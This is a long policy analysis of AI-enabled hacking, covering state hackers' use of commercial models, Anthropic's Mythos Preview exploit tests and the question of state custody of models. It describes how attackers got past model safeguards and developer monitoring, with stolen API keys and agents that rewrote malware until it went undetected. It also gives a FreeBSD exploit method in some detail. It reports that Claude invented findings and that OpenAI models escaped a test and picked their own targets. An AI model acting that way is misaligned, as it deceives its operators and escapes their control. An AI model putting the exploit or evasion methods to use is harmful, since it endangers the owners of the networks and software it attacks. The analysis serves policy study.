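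Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017), in *Taking Stock*, reported a higher figure than RAND's. They found that more than one person had discovered the same flaw in 12.7 percent of cases overall, 10.8 percent for the Chrome browser and 21.9 percent for Android phones. An earlier version of their paper gave 15 to 20 percent, before Herr and Schneier (2017), in *What You See Is What You Get*, acknowledged two mistakes. The two figures can't be compared directly, because theirs covers flaws in heavily searched products over several years, while RAND's is a yearly rate for flaws that someone was hiding. If 12.7 percent were a yearly rate, the agency would keep about 87 of its 100 flaws after a year.

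Both studies are from 2017, when people did most of the searching. Since then AI models have made it much more common for several people to find the same flaw, at least in open-source code. Willy Tarreau, who helps handle security reports for the Linux kernel, wrote in spring 2026 that reports had risen from two or three a week to five to ten a day. He added that every day two people now reported the same bug, which had "never happened before" (quoted in Simon Willison's Weblog, 2026). Lbath and colleagues report that Linux maintainers now ask people to treat any bug found with a language model as already public. In October 2026 three parties reported the same flaw in PHP, a language that many websites use, within six weeks, and attackers were trying to exploit it before the agreed period of secrecy ended.

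People are also finding older flaws, which should worry an agency that has collected flaws for years. Lbath and colleagues found that, where the age of the code is known, people reported severe bugs at least ten years old 6 to 11 times as often in the summer and early autumn of 2026 as in 2025.

The Windows test gives reasons to think that agencies can still hoard flaws. Its models often found the same flaws, so their 110 findings covered only 70 distinct ones. But they found only 58, or about a quarter, of the 228 flaws that Microsoft had fixed in that code between January and September 2026. An agency's best flaws may be harder to find than those 228, since somebody had already found and reported those.

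Later AI searches may still find flaws that earlier ones missed. *HoF-Bench* (2026) tested whether ten cheap models could find flaws that AI had already discovered in real software. Four scans by the same model found roughly 12 to 20 more flaws than one scan, and dividing the scans among different models found even more, because the models miss different flaws.

A flaw also stays useful for a while after someone reports it. Lbath and colleagues found that, in a sample of advisories, the median time from report to fix was between 96 and 119 days in every year from 2016 to 2026. When finders reported flaws in bulk to outside maintainers, the maintainers fixed only 5 to 26 percent. An agency could therefore break into many networks with known flaws and would need fewer secret ones.

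An agency that expects its stockpiled exploits to lose value might use them now. The forum post *Will intelligence agencies and hackers be incentivized to burn their stockpiled 0-days* raises this possibility but also gives reasons an agency might hold back. The most valuable flaws may be ones that AI models can't find, a rare opportunity may be worth waiting for, and an agency that will soon have a flaw-finding model can replace what it loses.

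On this evidence, AI makes ordinary flaws less worth hoarding, especially in open-source code, but perhaps not rare flaws in closed products. An agency then cares less about its stock of exploits and more about its ability to make new ones, so it has more reason to disclose the flaws it finds and to want a good model.

### How a model differs from an exploit

| | Exploit | Model that can hack |
|---|---|---|
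| Generality | Works on certain versions of one product | Can search most code, and does much other work |
| Shelf life | Fades as users install the patch | No patch ends it, but rivals may match it within months |
| Commercial use | Few lawful buyers besides governments | Businesses and the public buy it |
| Cost of running | Almost nothing, but each use may expose it | Computing time for every search, with no certain result |
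| Ease of copying | One insider can carry off a small file | The weights are far larger, and a thief needs powerful chips to run them |

Coruna is a fairly broad set of exploits, but it works only on iPhones with software released between September 2019 and December 2023. A model can switch from attacking iPhones to attacking routers in an afternoon, and its skill may extend beyond software. Schneier on Security's *How Dangerous Is Anthropic’s Mythos AI?* (2026) argues that such models could also search tax codes and safety regulations for loopholes, which legislators take years to close.

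An agency can hope to keep a good exploit to itself for years, but a model gives it a shorter advantage. Anthropic compared its restricted Mythos Preview with GLM 5.3, an open-weight model released four months after Mythos reached its first partners. GLM built complete exploits in 12 percent of 410 attempts and Mythos in 14 percent, according to Lbath and colleagues. An agency that kept Mythos to itself would have denied others most of this ability for about four months.

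Google's researchers recovered the whole Coruna kit by watching attackers use it. A model is easier to keep secret in this respect, because its victims see only what it did and can't reconstruct the weights from that. An agency could use a secret model many times without revealing it, though the exploits it wrote would be as exposed as any others.

### Weapon or workshop

It seems natural for the military or an intelligence agency to hold a model that is itself a weapon. But if the model is a means of making weapons, the state might leave it in private hands and control what it makes, as it does with Trenchant.

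Much of what models do is vulnerability research, the work of finding flaws in software. The essay *Vulnerability Research Is Cooked* predicts that people will do a large part of the most valuable research by pointing an agent at source code and asking for zero-days. Someone must still decide whether to patch each flaw the agent finds or use it in an attack. The Internet Governance Project (2026) argues that fixing flaws, rather than finding them, is now the scarce part of security work. If so, a state that barred everyone else from using models for this research would delay repairs as well as attacks.

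The workshop comparison doesn't settle who should hold a model. A uranium enrichment plant is also a workshop, and governments guard such plants about as closely as they guard bombs. A supporter of custody could add that a model, unlike a workshop, can use what it makes. OpenAI's models did so when they escaped their test in July 2026, and no person chose the targets. A proposal in Just Security would have officials test and certify AI systems before they take part in government-approved operations, and would require that operators be able to shut them down. Armed forces set similar requirements for weapons.

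The comparison with uranium fails because AI models that can hack also have many commercial uses. Enriched uranium has few buyers, and a government can license them all, but a model that finds a flaw in a router can also write software for banks and answer students' questions. The same weights can do ordinary work or serve as a weapon, depending on whether someone has connected them to a target and instructed them to attack it. The state can control that connection by approving targets, monitoring the agent and punishing misuse, while the company keeps the weights.

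The company could still refuse to supply the model, and because of that risk some forecasters expect agencies to take custody of such models. The NSA reportedly already uses Mythos for offensive operations, with Anthropic's support. It could tolerate losing a single exploit, but losing a model that made most of its exploits would harm it far more.

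## State-sponsored hackers using commercial models since 2025

Hackers working for China, Russia, Iran and North Korea have all used American commercial models. Supporters of custody can argue that if a company can't keep foreign spies off its model, the state should hold the model instead. Since 2025, AI companies have published enough about these hackers to test that argument.

### The campaign of September 2025

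In mid-September 2025 Anthropic noticed suspicious activity on Claude Code, a tool that lets its Claude models write and run software. After investigating for ten days, it concluded in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) that a Chinese state-sponsored group, which it calls GTG-1002, was using the tool to break into computer networks. The hackers had about 30 targets in several countries, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed "a handful" of successful intrusions. CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* reports that at least 30 organisations were breached, but that is the number targeted.

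The hackers had built a program that assigned jobs to several copies of Claude, connected them to hacking tools and kept track of the results. A person started each campaign by entering a target. Claude surveyed the target's network and looked for weaknesses, often working on several targets at once. When it found a weakness, it wrote an exploit, tested it and reported to the operators, who decided whether to go ahead. Once inside, Claude collected passwords and other credentials, tried them on other machines and searched databases for anything worth stealing. The operators approved access to the most sensitive systems and chose what to take. Claude also kept records of each attack. Anthropic found signs that the group later passed its access to other teams for longer-term spying.

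Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work. People made perhaps four to six critical decisions in each campaign, according to a summary on the company's website. At its busiest, Claude made thousands of requests, often several per second. Anthropic first wrote "thousands of requests per second" in the summary and corrected it the next day.

Anthropic's figure of 10 to 20 percent for the human share of the work in the whole operation is a rough estimate. Anthropic inferred it from the pace and volume of the requests and gives no formula. In one of its examples, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a flaw, and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the work. In another, Claude spent two to six hours emptying a database, and the person spent five to twenty minutes. Measured by time, people did only about 3 to 5 percent of the work in these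 examples. They presumably spent more of their time on other steps, such as choosing targets.

Claude made mistakes that a competent human hacker would not. It frequently overstated its findings and sometimes invented them, for example by reporting credentials that didn't work or presenting public information as a secret discovery. The operators therefore had to check all its findings, which Anthropic considered an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

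The sustained activity eventually triggered Anthropic's detection systems. The company banned the accounts as it identified them, warned the affected organisations and shared what it had learned with "relevant authorities", which it did not name. By then, the hackers had stolen data from some of their targets.

### The dispute over the evidence

Security researchers quickly criticised the report. Kevin Beaumont, a British researcher, complained that it contained no indicators of compromise, which are technical traces (such as server addresses) that other organisations can use to check whether the same hackers have been in their systems. He also said the techniques were all "off-the-shelf" and defenders could already detect them. A consultant quoted by The Stack rated the report "90% Flex 10% Value". In heise online's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack*, the researcher Daniel Card called the report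 a "marketing stunt", and Dan Tentler, the founder of a security company, doubted that the attackers could get models to do what nobody else could.

Jen Easterly, a former director of CISA, gave Anthropic credit for disclosing the campaign but said outsiders still couldn't tell which tasks AI had sped up, how often people had to step in, or how reliable the results were.

Anthropic also sells Claude and recommends AI for cyber defence in its report, so the claim that Claude can do the work of a skilled team of hackers is good advertising. But Anthropic admits in the same report that Claude's safeguards failed and that Claude made things up, which a company that only wanted publicity could have left out.

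Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, answered some of the criticism in an interview with CyberScoop. He said the company had privately given indicators of compromise to technology firms, research laboratories and others that it had information-sharing agreements with. He agreed that people had built the program that directed Claude, and called this the hardest part of the system. He estimated that the campaign would have needed a team of about ten without AI, but said it still needed a human operator, so it was "not fully automatic or fully agentic".

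Anthropic reported that the hackers relied overwhelmingly on open-source tools, and claimed that a model could operate them with little supervision. The objection that the tools were common is therefore weaker than it seems, because ordinary tools still pose a new problem if one person can now use them to break into 30 targets at once. Easterly's questions are harder to answer, because the 80 to 90 percent figure depends on records that only Anthropic and perhaps some of its partners have seen.

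The same is true of the attribution to China. Klein pointed to servers and behaviour that overlapped with those of earlier Chinese state hackers, and to targets that would interest China's Ministry of State Security. The hackers also mostly worked from nine to six, took weekends off and appeared to stop for a Chinese holiday. Office hours are weak evidence of state sponsorship, since employees of a private Chinese company would keep them too. The overlap with earlier hackers is better evidence, but the public can't check it, and Klein said he could not reveal everything that had led the company to blame China.

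Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, found it odd that Chinese state hackers would use a closely watched American model when they could build their own. She suggested that they wanted Anthropic to catch them, as a message to Washington. A simpler explanation is that Claude was good at the work and the hackers expected to finish some of it before anyone noticed, which they did.

Later reports have strengthened Anthropic's case. Anthropic's next large report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026), includes the kind of public indicators that Beaumont had found lacking in the first one. It describes hackers of many kinds working in the same way, and Google has since described similar systems. These reports don't prove the figures for GTG-1002, but by late 2026 it was no longer reasonable to doubt that a model could carry out most of an intrusion.

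### From routine help to autonomous intrusion

State hackers had used commercial models for years before GTG-1002, mostly as assistants. In February 2024 OpenAI and Microsoft said they had shut out five groups linked to China, Iran, North Korea and Russia, which had used OpenAI's models for tasks such as translating documents and fixing code. In November 2025 Google's Threat Intelligence Group, which tracks hackers, reported that North Korean, Iranian and Chinese groups were using Google's Gemini model at all stages of their operations, from researching targets to extracting stolen data. *State-Sponsored Hackers Turn Google’s AI Into Full-Spectrum Attack Assistant* (McCann, 2026) reports that Google had added Russia to the list by February 2026.

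Hackers can use a model at every stage of an attack without letting it run the attack. TechNadu's *State-Backed Hackers Use Gemini AI for Cyberattacks Aimed at Cyber Espionage* describes how some of the Chinese groups in Google's February report used Gemini. APT41 used it to help debug exploit code. Mustang Panda used it to gather information on particular people, some of them in Pakistan, and on separatist organisations. APT31 went further, using it to automate the analysis of vulnerabilities and produce plans for testing specific targets. If an agency had denied these groups an American model, it would have slowed them somewhat, but they could have done most of this work without one.

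The Russian group that Anthropic calls GTG-20006 relied on AI much more heavily. Anthropic's evidence is consistent with public reports linking the group to Midnight Blizzard, Microsoft's name for a Russian espionage group. GTG-20006 targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe, including ministries, embassies and drone manufacturers. It copied the mailboxes of at least two makers of drone components and took more than 300,000 national identity records from a government technology authority in North Africa.

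Claude helped the group with nearly everything, from setting up phishing sites to sorting hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data. When a security product recognised the group's malicious software, AI agents rewrote the software until the product no longer recognised it. Spies normally have to build a new tool each time security companies learn to recognise an old one, but this group could do so with very little effort. A person still chose each target. Part of this account has outside support, because Microsoft had described in July 2026 how the group attacked hotel guests through the Wi-Fi.

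GTG-10007, a group of Chinese speakers probably based in Changsha, came closer to doing the kind of research an intelligence agency does itself. It targeted about 50 organisations and had Claude search security products for new flaws around the clock. One of its automated searches, aimed at network equipment, produced more than a dozen possible zero-days in a month. The hackers confirmed several previously unknown flaws in a major security product on their own test machines.

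GTG-10007 may have been a contractor, a training exercise or a private venture hoping for a government customer. Anthropic does not say that the Chinese state sponsored it. Two of the operators were undergraduates, and one was applying for a job in offensive hacking at a Chinese security company. The group collected foreign military documents that a state would want, but Anthropic also reports that the group's hands-on intrusions concentrated on victims inside China. A handful of people with commercial accounts had set up a small version of the vulnerability research that the NSA does with trained specialists.

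Criminals and activists have done at least as much with commercial models. Associates of ShinyHunters, a criminal group that steals data for ransom, broke into a software company and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers. One French-speaking activist went after 42 targets, including political parties and media outlets, and gained access to at least 14 of them. Anthropic concludes that the skill shown in an attack no longer indicates whether a state is behind it, because a lone hacker can now run a campaign that once required a team.

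Google has also found criminals ahead of states in using AI to hack. In May 2026 Google Threat Intelligence Group reported the first use of a zero-day exploit that it believed was developed with AI. The hacker was a criminal who planned to use it on a large scale, and Google may have prevented that attack by finding the flaw first. In September, according to Cybersecurity Dive, a Google researcher said that defenders could assume "all threat actors are using AI in some capacity". ITPro reported that state-linked groups, including the Chinese group UNC6508, had broadened their use of AI by then.

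In November 2026 Google described what it believes was the first attack that AI ran from start to finish. *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026) reports that the hackers had built a system that watched for software patches, worked out which flaw each patch fixed, wrote an exploit and used it on organisations that hadn't yet installed the patch. The system mainly targeted French media, entertainment and education websites. Comments in the code were in Russian, but Google did not name a group or a state. Google also saw a group linked to China building an automated system, probably for espionage.

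These systems are fast but conspicuous. The one Google described left a lot of evidence behind, which matters more to a spy who wants to read a ministry's email for years than to a criminal who wants quick money. This may be partly why GTG-20006 kept people in charge of targeting. Anthropic warns against treating autonomy as a measure of harm, because a person directed every step in several of the most serious break-ins it found.

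Attackers are also using more zero-days. Google counted 22 in use in August 2026, up from 11 per month earlier that year and an average of eight per month in 2025. The count includes attacks of all kinds and does not show how many of the flaws were found by AI.

### What governments did

Congress was the first part of the US government to respond in public to GTG-1002. On 26 November 2025, 13 days after Anthropic's disclosure, the House Committee on Homeland Security (2025) wrote to Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. It asked him to testify at a hearing on 17 December, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO called to testify on Chinese AI cyberattack* (2025). CyberScoop reported that the letter commended the company for disclosing the campaign. The committee also invited Google and Quantum Xchange, an encryption company. Its announcement, *Homeland Republicans Request Anthropic, Google,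 Quantum Xchange Testimony* (2025), called the operation "partially autonomous", a more cautious description than many headlines gave.

The committee's chairman, Andrew Garbarino, wrote in the letter that the campaign showed what state hackers could do with commercial American AI "even when providers maintain strong safeguards and respond rapidly to signs of misuse", as quoted in the Washington Examiner's *House committee invites Anthropic CEO to testify on Chinese AI cyberattack*. A government might reasonably respond to that by seeking much tighter control. The committee instead asked for testimony, and in June 2026 it was still gathering information from companies. Joyce (2026), in *Testimony of Sandra Joyce*, told it about the work of Google's threat intelligence team, which she leads.

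The intelligence agencies' role is harder to establish. Anthropic credits its own team with discovering GTG-1002 and says only that it coordinated with authorities during the investigation. Those authorities may have included the FBI, the NSA or foreign agencies, and they may have used the information in secret operations. There is no public evidence that an agency tipped the company off, closed the accounts or asked for control of the model. Tips can also come from outside government. A tip from All Eyes on Wagner, a research project that tracks Russian mercenaries, led to the discovery of a Russian propaganda operation described in Anthropic's September report.

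The agencies' public statements have mostly been warnings to defenders. In June 2026 the cyber agencies of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) said that AI would transform attack and defence, and that "the timeline is not years, it is months." CyberScoop reported that the agencies expected advanced hacking abilities to become widely available within the year, despite AI companies' efforts to withhold or restrict their models. The NSA's announcements on frontier models include this statement and a September warning, issued with the FBI and CISA, about Chinese companies copying American models.

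Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) is part of GCHQ, the country's signals-intelligence agency. In November 2026 the centre's head, Richard Horne, said that China was "best positioned" to use AI against critical British infrastructure. He also accused Russia of sustained attempts to get into military networks and Iran of malicious operations around the world, according to The Straits Times' *UK must expect AI-powered attack on critical infrastructure within two years* (2026). All three countries have repeatedly denied similar accusations.

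Horne blamed weaknesses that organisations had tolerated for too long, and told them to fix their systems. He did not call for the state to control the models. NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) likewise expects AI to make attackers faster and more efficient without changing their goals much. NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*, published in December, says that frontier models change the risks for all organisations.

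These statements can't rule out that the agencies privately wanted control of a model, since they would not necessarily say so in advice to supermarkets and water companies. The statements do show that for a year after GTG-1002, the agencies used the evidence of misuse mainly to urge others to improve their defences. Fear of foreign intelligence services played a part in the June 2026 order that restricted two Anthropic models, but Congress and the agencies had imposed no such restriction after the misuse of ordinary Claude models.

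### Monitoring or custody

The argument for custody depends on developers being unable to police their own models adequately. Developers have a large advantage in this work because every request to a model on their servers passes through their systems. Automated filters flag suspicious requests, and investigators then look for connected accounts and close them. Google does much the same, using filters, safeguards inside the model and account closures. An agency could do this only by reading the requests of millions of customers, many of them American, which would raise serious legal problems for a foreign-intelligence service.

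But monitoring often catches hackers late. GTG-1002 had stolen data before Anthropic stopped it, and GTG-20006 built a large operation with the company's models. Closing an account also does little to stop a hacker who is using someone else's. Hackers steal API keys, the codes that let a customer's software use a model, so that their requests appear to come from that customer. ShinyHunters associates used one stolen key for about three weeks, and the French-speaking activist ran a campaign for a month using only stolen keys.

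Developers also see only the part of an operation that uses their own models. Anthropic could not see what GTG-1002 might have been doing with other companies' models. The system that Google described in November combined frontier models with others that the hackers ran on their own machines, where no developer could monitor or stop their use.

Custody would solve some of these problems, but only by severely restricting access to the models. GTG-1002 used a programming tool that anyone could buy. To keep the group from using it, the US government would have had to withdraw the tool from everyone or approve each customer, and thieves could still have stolen an approved customer's key. Vetting customers, one of the policies that Cheng and Katzke listed, would not require custody. Developers could also watch more closely for sudden changes in how a customer uses a key, and governments could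 require developers to report state hackers within a fixed time.

Custody of American models also wouldn't affect the models that hackers run themselves. Several of the groups in Anthropic's September report used free, publicly available programs that organise AI agents for hacking. A hacker can connect such a program to a different model if the first becomes unavailable. The replacement may be worse, so losing the best American models would still slow some attackers. That benefit would shrink as other models caught up, which the Five Eyes agencies expected within months.

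An intelligence agency might prefer foreign hackers to use an American company's model. GTG-1002's use of Claude left Anthropic with a record of the group's targets, tools and working hours, much of it written by Claude at the group's direction. Without Claude, the group might have used a model whose records no American could see. Supporters of state custody can answer that victims lost data in the process, and that the government learns only what the company chooses to share. Those are good reasons for compulsory reporting and faster detection, neither of which requires the state to own or run the model.

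The case for giving intelligence agencies custody of models would be stronger if foreign spies got hold of one that could do things no other could, because even a few days of undetected use might then do great damage. Anthropic says it found no malicious hacking with its strongest models, Fable and Mythos, which have additional safeguards. A Russian-speaking criminal did try to get into a Claude model that Anthropic had not yet released, attacking about 30 AI companies in four days, but failed.

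## An unreleased model: Claude Mythos Preview

State hackers had reached Claude through products that anyone could buy or access with a stolen key. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced its next model, Claude Mythos Preview, but said it had no plans for a general release because the model was too good at finding and exploiting software flaws. It offered the model to selected defenders instead.

Anthropic named this arrangement Project Glasswing. Its launch announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), lists eleven partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software also got access. Anthropic promised them up to $100 million worth of free use and gave $4 million to groups that look after open-source software.

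In June the company added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to the original 50 or so. Many of the new organisations provide power, water, healthcare or communications, which the first group had hardly covered. By then the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026).

### Anthropic's own tests

*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic's researchers tested the model. They put a program and its source code on a machine with no internet connection and asked the model to find a security flaw. To save effort, the model first rated each file from 1 to 5 for how likely it was to contain a flaw. Many copies then searched in parallel, each starting from a different file. Another copy read their reports and threw out flaws too minor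 to matter.

In OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, the model found a 27-year-old flaw that let an attacker crash a machine over the network. The search took a thousand runs, cost less than $20,000 and produced several dozen other findings. The run that found this flaw cost under $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run would succeed.

The model went further with FreeBSD, a related system, where it found a 17-year-old flaw and wrote a working exploit for it. FreeBSD's file-sharing service copied part of each incoming message into a space with room for 96 bytes, but accepted up to 400. An attacker could therefore overwrite 304 bytes of neighbouring memory and make the machine run the attacker's commands. Only 200 of those bytes were usable and the commands took up more than 1,000, so the model split them across six messages. The first five stored pieces of the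 commands in memory, and the sixth ran them, which gave the attacker full control of the server.

No person helped with the FreeBSD exploit after the first request. In other cases people did more. For example, the model found and combined flaws in several web browsers by itself, but Anthropic's researchers then worked with it to make the attacks more serious. Contractors also reviewed 198 of the model's reports and agreed exactly with its severity rating in 89 percent of them.

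Anthropic did not train the model specifically to hack. Carlini and colleagues attribute its hacking ability to general improvements in programming, reasoning and working without supervision. If they are right, any developer that makes its models better at programming will probably also make them better at hacking.

Stories about single flaws don't show how much better the model was than earlier ones, so Anthropic compared it with Claude Opus 4.6, its best public model at the time, on two of its own tests. One used flaws in Firefox that Mozilla had already fixed. The other, based on a collection of open-source projects called OSS-Fuzz, graded how badly a model could make a program fail. In May, *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) added results from two new academic tests. ExploitBench uses 41 known flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs web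 pages' code. ExploitGym uses 898 known flaws in many programs and allows two hours for each.

| Test | What counts as success | Claude Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firefox | A working exploit | 2 in several hundred attempts | 181 |
| OSS-Fuzz | Full control of an up-to-date program | None | 10 programs |
| ExploitBench | Running any code inside V8 | None of 41 | 21 of 41 |
| ExploitGym | Running forbidden code by way of the intended flaw | 15 of 898 | 157 of 898 |

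Some of these tests were easier than real attacks. The Firefox test left out the browser's sandbox, a barrier that keeps a web page's code away from the rest of the computer, and ExploitGym switched off some standard defences. But ExploitGym's results also understate the model's skill in one respect. ExploitGym estimates that only 60 to 70 percent of its flaws can be exploited in this way, so Mythos Preview succeeded on roughly a quarter of those.

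The model also failed at some important tasks. In several thousand scans of the Linux kernel, the core of the system that runs most of the world's servers, it found flaws that an attacker could trigger remotely but could not turn any of them into a working exploit. Its only working Linux exploits required the attacker to already have an ordinary account on the machine. One of these, which combined already public flaws, took less than a day and cost under $2,000.

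Outsiders could check little of this in April, because software makers had fixed fewer than one percent of the flaws and Anthropic would not describe the rest. Instead, the company published a digital fingerprint of some of the reports it was withholding. When Anthropic releases a report, anyone can confirm that the report matches the fingerprint and so existed in April. Carlini and colleagues concede that, until then, the file behind the fingerprint could be empty.

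### The 32-step attack

*Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports two kinds of test by the AI Security Institute, the British government's testing body, which had no stake in the model's sales. In the first, a model has to break into a small system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Mythos Preview succeeded 73 percent of the time on the expert-level tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025.

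The second test, "The Last Ones", simulated an attack on a company's network. The attack has 32 steps, from scouting the network to taking full control of it, and the institute estimates that a person would need 20 hours to complete them. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6.

Each attempt could use up to 100 million tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes. The institute doesn't say what an attempt cost. At the price Anthropic set for Glasswing partners once their free use ran out, 100 million tokens would cost between $2,500 and $12,500, depending on how many the model read and how many it wrote. The model's results were still improving as it approached the limit, so an attacker who could afford more tokens could expect to do better.

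Real networks would be harder to attack, because the simulated one had no staff watching for intruders and lacked many of the security tools that companies use. The test also did not penalize the model for actions that would have set off alarms. The institute concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended companies by itself once it had a way in, but it could not tell whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones. The test did not measure whether the model could stay in a network unnoticed, which matters more to spies than to criminals.

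The AI Security Institute later tested a newer version of the model. It finished The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and a second network, "Cooling Tower", in three of ten, according to the institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. The earlier version had never finished Cooling Tower. With only ten attempts at each, luck could explain some of the improvement. But a government that tests a model once, before release, may underestimate what the version customers get can do.

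### The models that followed

OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the first rival to come close. It scored 71.4 percent on the British institute's expert-level tasks and Mythos Preview scored 68.6, a difference within the margin of error, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. GPT-5.5 also finished The Last Ones in three of ten attempts. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) points out that these comparisons used the earlier version of Mythos Preview, though many people took them to mean that OpenAI had caught up within weeks. Epoch, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that the version Glasswing partners used was much better than GPT-5.5 at developing exploits.

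Anthropic's next models improved more gradually. Mythos 5, released in June, completed 36.7 percent of the attacks in a test by the security company Irregular, compared with 29.2 percent for Mythos Preview. Mythos 5.1, which partners had by early October, did at least as well as Mythos 5 across Anthropic's internal hacking tests.

OpenAI reported a larger change. Its safety rules rate a model's hacking skill as "Critical" if it can find zero-days in many well-protected, important systems and write exploits for them without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such targets when given only a general goal. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, OpenAI said it could no longer rule out that a coming model, Astra, had reached this level. Less than four weeks later, it released GPT-6 Astra to the public and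 confirmed in its *Safety overview* (2026) that the model had reached the Critical level.

Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* is an outside evaluation. On short, separate tasks, Astra succeeded every time at simulated network attacks and at finding and exploiting flaws. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, had scored 94 percent on the network attacks and 85 percent on finding and exploiting flaws. But at evasion, Astra scored 52 percent and Sol 51. Irregular also found that Astra did not successfully attack fully hardened targets. By autumn 2026, the best models could do most of what the British tests had required in April, but there is much less evidence that they could do it undetected. An intelligence agency that depends on staying hidden would still need its own specialists for that part of the work.

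### A jump or a trend

Meserole told Congress in June, on thin evidence, that the models' hacking skill continued a long trend and was not "an unexpected jump in capability". Anthropic has described Mythos Preview both as a jump and as part of a trend. Its *System Card* (2026), the safety report released with the model, mentions a "striking leap" in test scores, and in May Cheng and colleagues called the model's skill at writing exploits a "step-change". Eleven days later, Anthropic wrote in its announcement of new Glasswing partners that the model "continues a long-term trend".

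Better measurements suggest that the answer depends on the skill. Exploit-writing did jump, judging by an index that Epoch built from about 15 hacking tests, most of which measure how well a model exploits known flaws. On this index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90 percent confidence interval of three to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead.

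Mythos Preview's ability to find flaws is harder to judge, because models already score close to the maximum on the existing tests. Epoch counted the serious flaws that 21 large organisations disclosed, and the number was 142 percent above the 2025 level in April and 262 percent above it in May. The increase may reflect a much better model, but Anthropic was also paying for an enormous amount of searching. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, had already searched their code with several AI tools. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms, and the lead maintainer saw no sign that it was better than the earlier tools.

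Meserole and Anthropic can both be largely right, because most of Meserole's examples concern finding flaws and most of Anthropic's concern exploiting them. An offensive agency would also be more interested in writing exploits than in finding flaws, but defenders need that skill too. Carlini and colleagues had expected one of FreeBSD's defences to block the attack, and they learned that it failed only because the model built a working exploit.

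The distinction matters because a government can plan for a trend. If officials know roughly when models will reach a certain skill, they can hire testers, write rules and decide in advance what they will do. If a jump surprises them, they have to use the powers and staff they already have, which favours emergency orders and agencies that already employ hackers. Someone extending Epoch's trend line would have expected a model as good as Mythos Preview around November 2026, but it came seven months earlier, in April. That gap would matter little to a government with a plan, but Congress usually needs more than seven months to pass a law.

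Even a trend can mislead planners if its pace changes. The British institute measures the length of the tasks that a model completes 80 percent of the time, counted in the hours an expert would need. In November 2025 it estimated that this length doubled every eight months, or almost tripled in a year. By February 2026 it estimated a doubling every 4.7 months, or an almost sixfold increase in a year. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both estimates, and the institute could not tell whether they were exceptions or the start of a faster trend. It was also running out of tasks long enough to test the models. It had only six that took eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six every time.

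Meserole concluded from the trend that companies and officials should strengthen the channels they already use to share information. That would suit the Frontier Model Forum's six members, including Anthropic and OpenAI, but it is also sensible advice. Still, officials who had followed how well the models found flaws would have struggled to foresee how quickly the models learned to exploit them.

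### The developer restricts its own model

Anthropic decided that the model was too dangerous to sell freely and chose who could use it, as the forecasters had expected the state to do. The company had been discussing the model's offensive and defensive abilities with US officials. But a day after the announcement the Trump administration had still not commented, according to ASIS International, an association of security professionals. The Pentagon was poorly placed to ask Anthropic for favours, because it had labelled the company a supply-chain risk earlier that year and a court had put the label on hold.

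A developer can act faster than a government. Many Glasswing partners had used the model for weeks before the public heard of it. Officials who wanted to hold it back would first have had to find a law that let them. A developer also knows its model better. According to Cheng and colleagues, when Anthropic made its decision, no public test of exploit-writing was hard enough to show what Mythos Preview could do. An official who relied on published scores could have missed the change that worried Anthropic most.

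The restriction also gave defenders a head start. Anthropic expected many other companies to have similar models within six to 12 months, perhaps without safeguards, and wanted its partners to repair their software before then. The benefit depends on how fast the partners could make those repairs, which Anthropic says are now the slow part.

The strongest objection is that a private firm decided who would be protected first. Anthropic's first partners were mostly large American technology companies, and power and water suppliers had to wait until June. Anthropic gave priority to organisations whose software matters to many people, and estimated that for most of the new partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. This is a reasonable way to ration a scarce tool, but it leaves out small utilities and clinics unless one of their suppliers is a partner. Anthropic thinks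 hundreds of thousands of organisations and individuals will probably need such tools, but about 200 organisations had Mythos Preview after the June expansion.

A software company in the programme could also use the model to search its products for flaws, while competitors outside had no access and nobody to appeal to. Amazon, Google and Microsoft were partners and also sold the model through their cloud services. There is no public evidence that Anthropic chose partners for commercial reasons, but a public body would normally have to explain such choices.

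Outsiders also have little influence over when a company relaxes its restrictions. On 2 June Anthropic wrote that it lacked safeguards strong enough to release such abilities to everyone, and that it knew of no other developer that had them. A week later it released a new model in two forms. *Behold Mythos!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, explains that Fable 5 was for the public and had extra safeguards, while Mythos 5 went to selected partners. The safeguards may have been ready sooner than expected, or Anthropic may have judged them good enough for a model that would refuse most hacking requests. Either way, the decision was Anthropic's until the US government intervened later that month.

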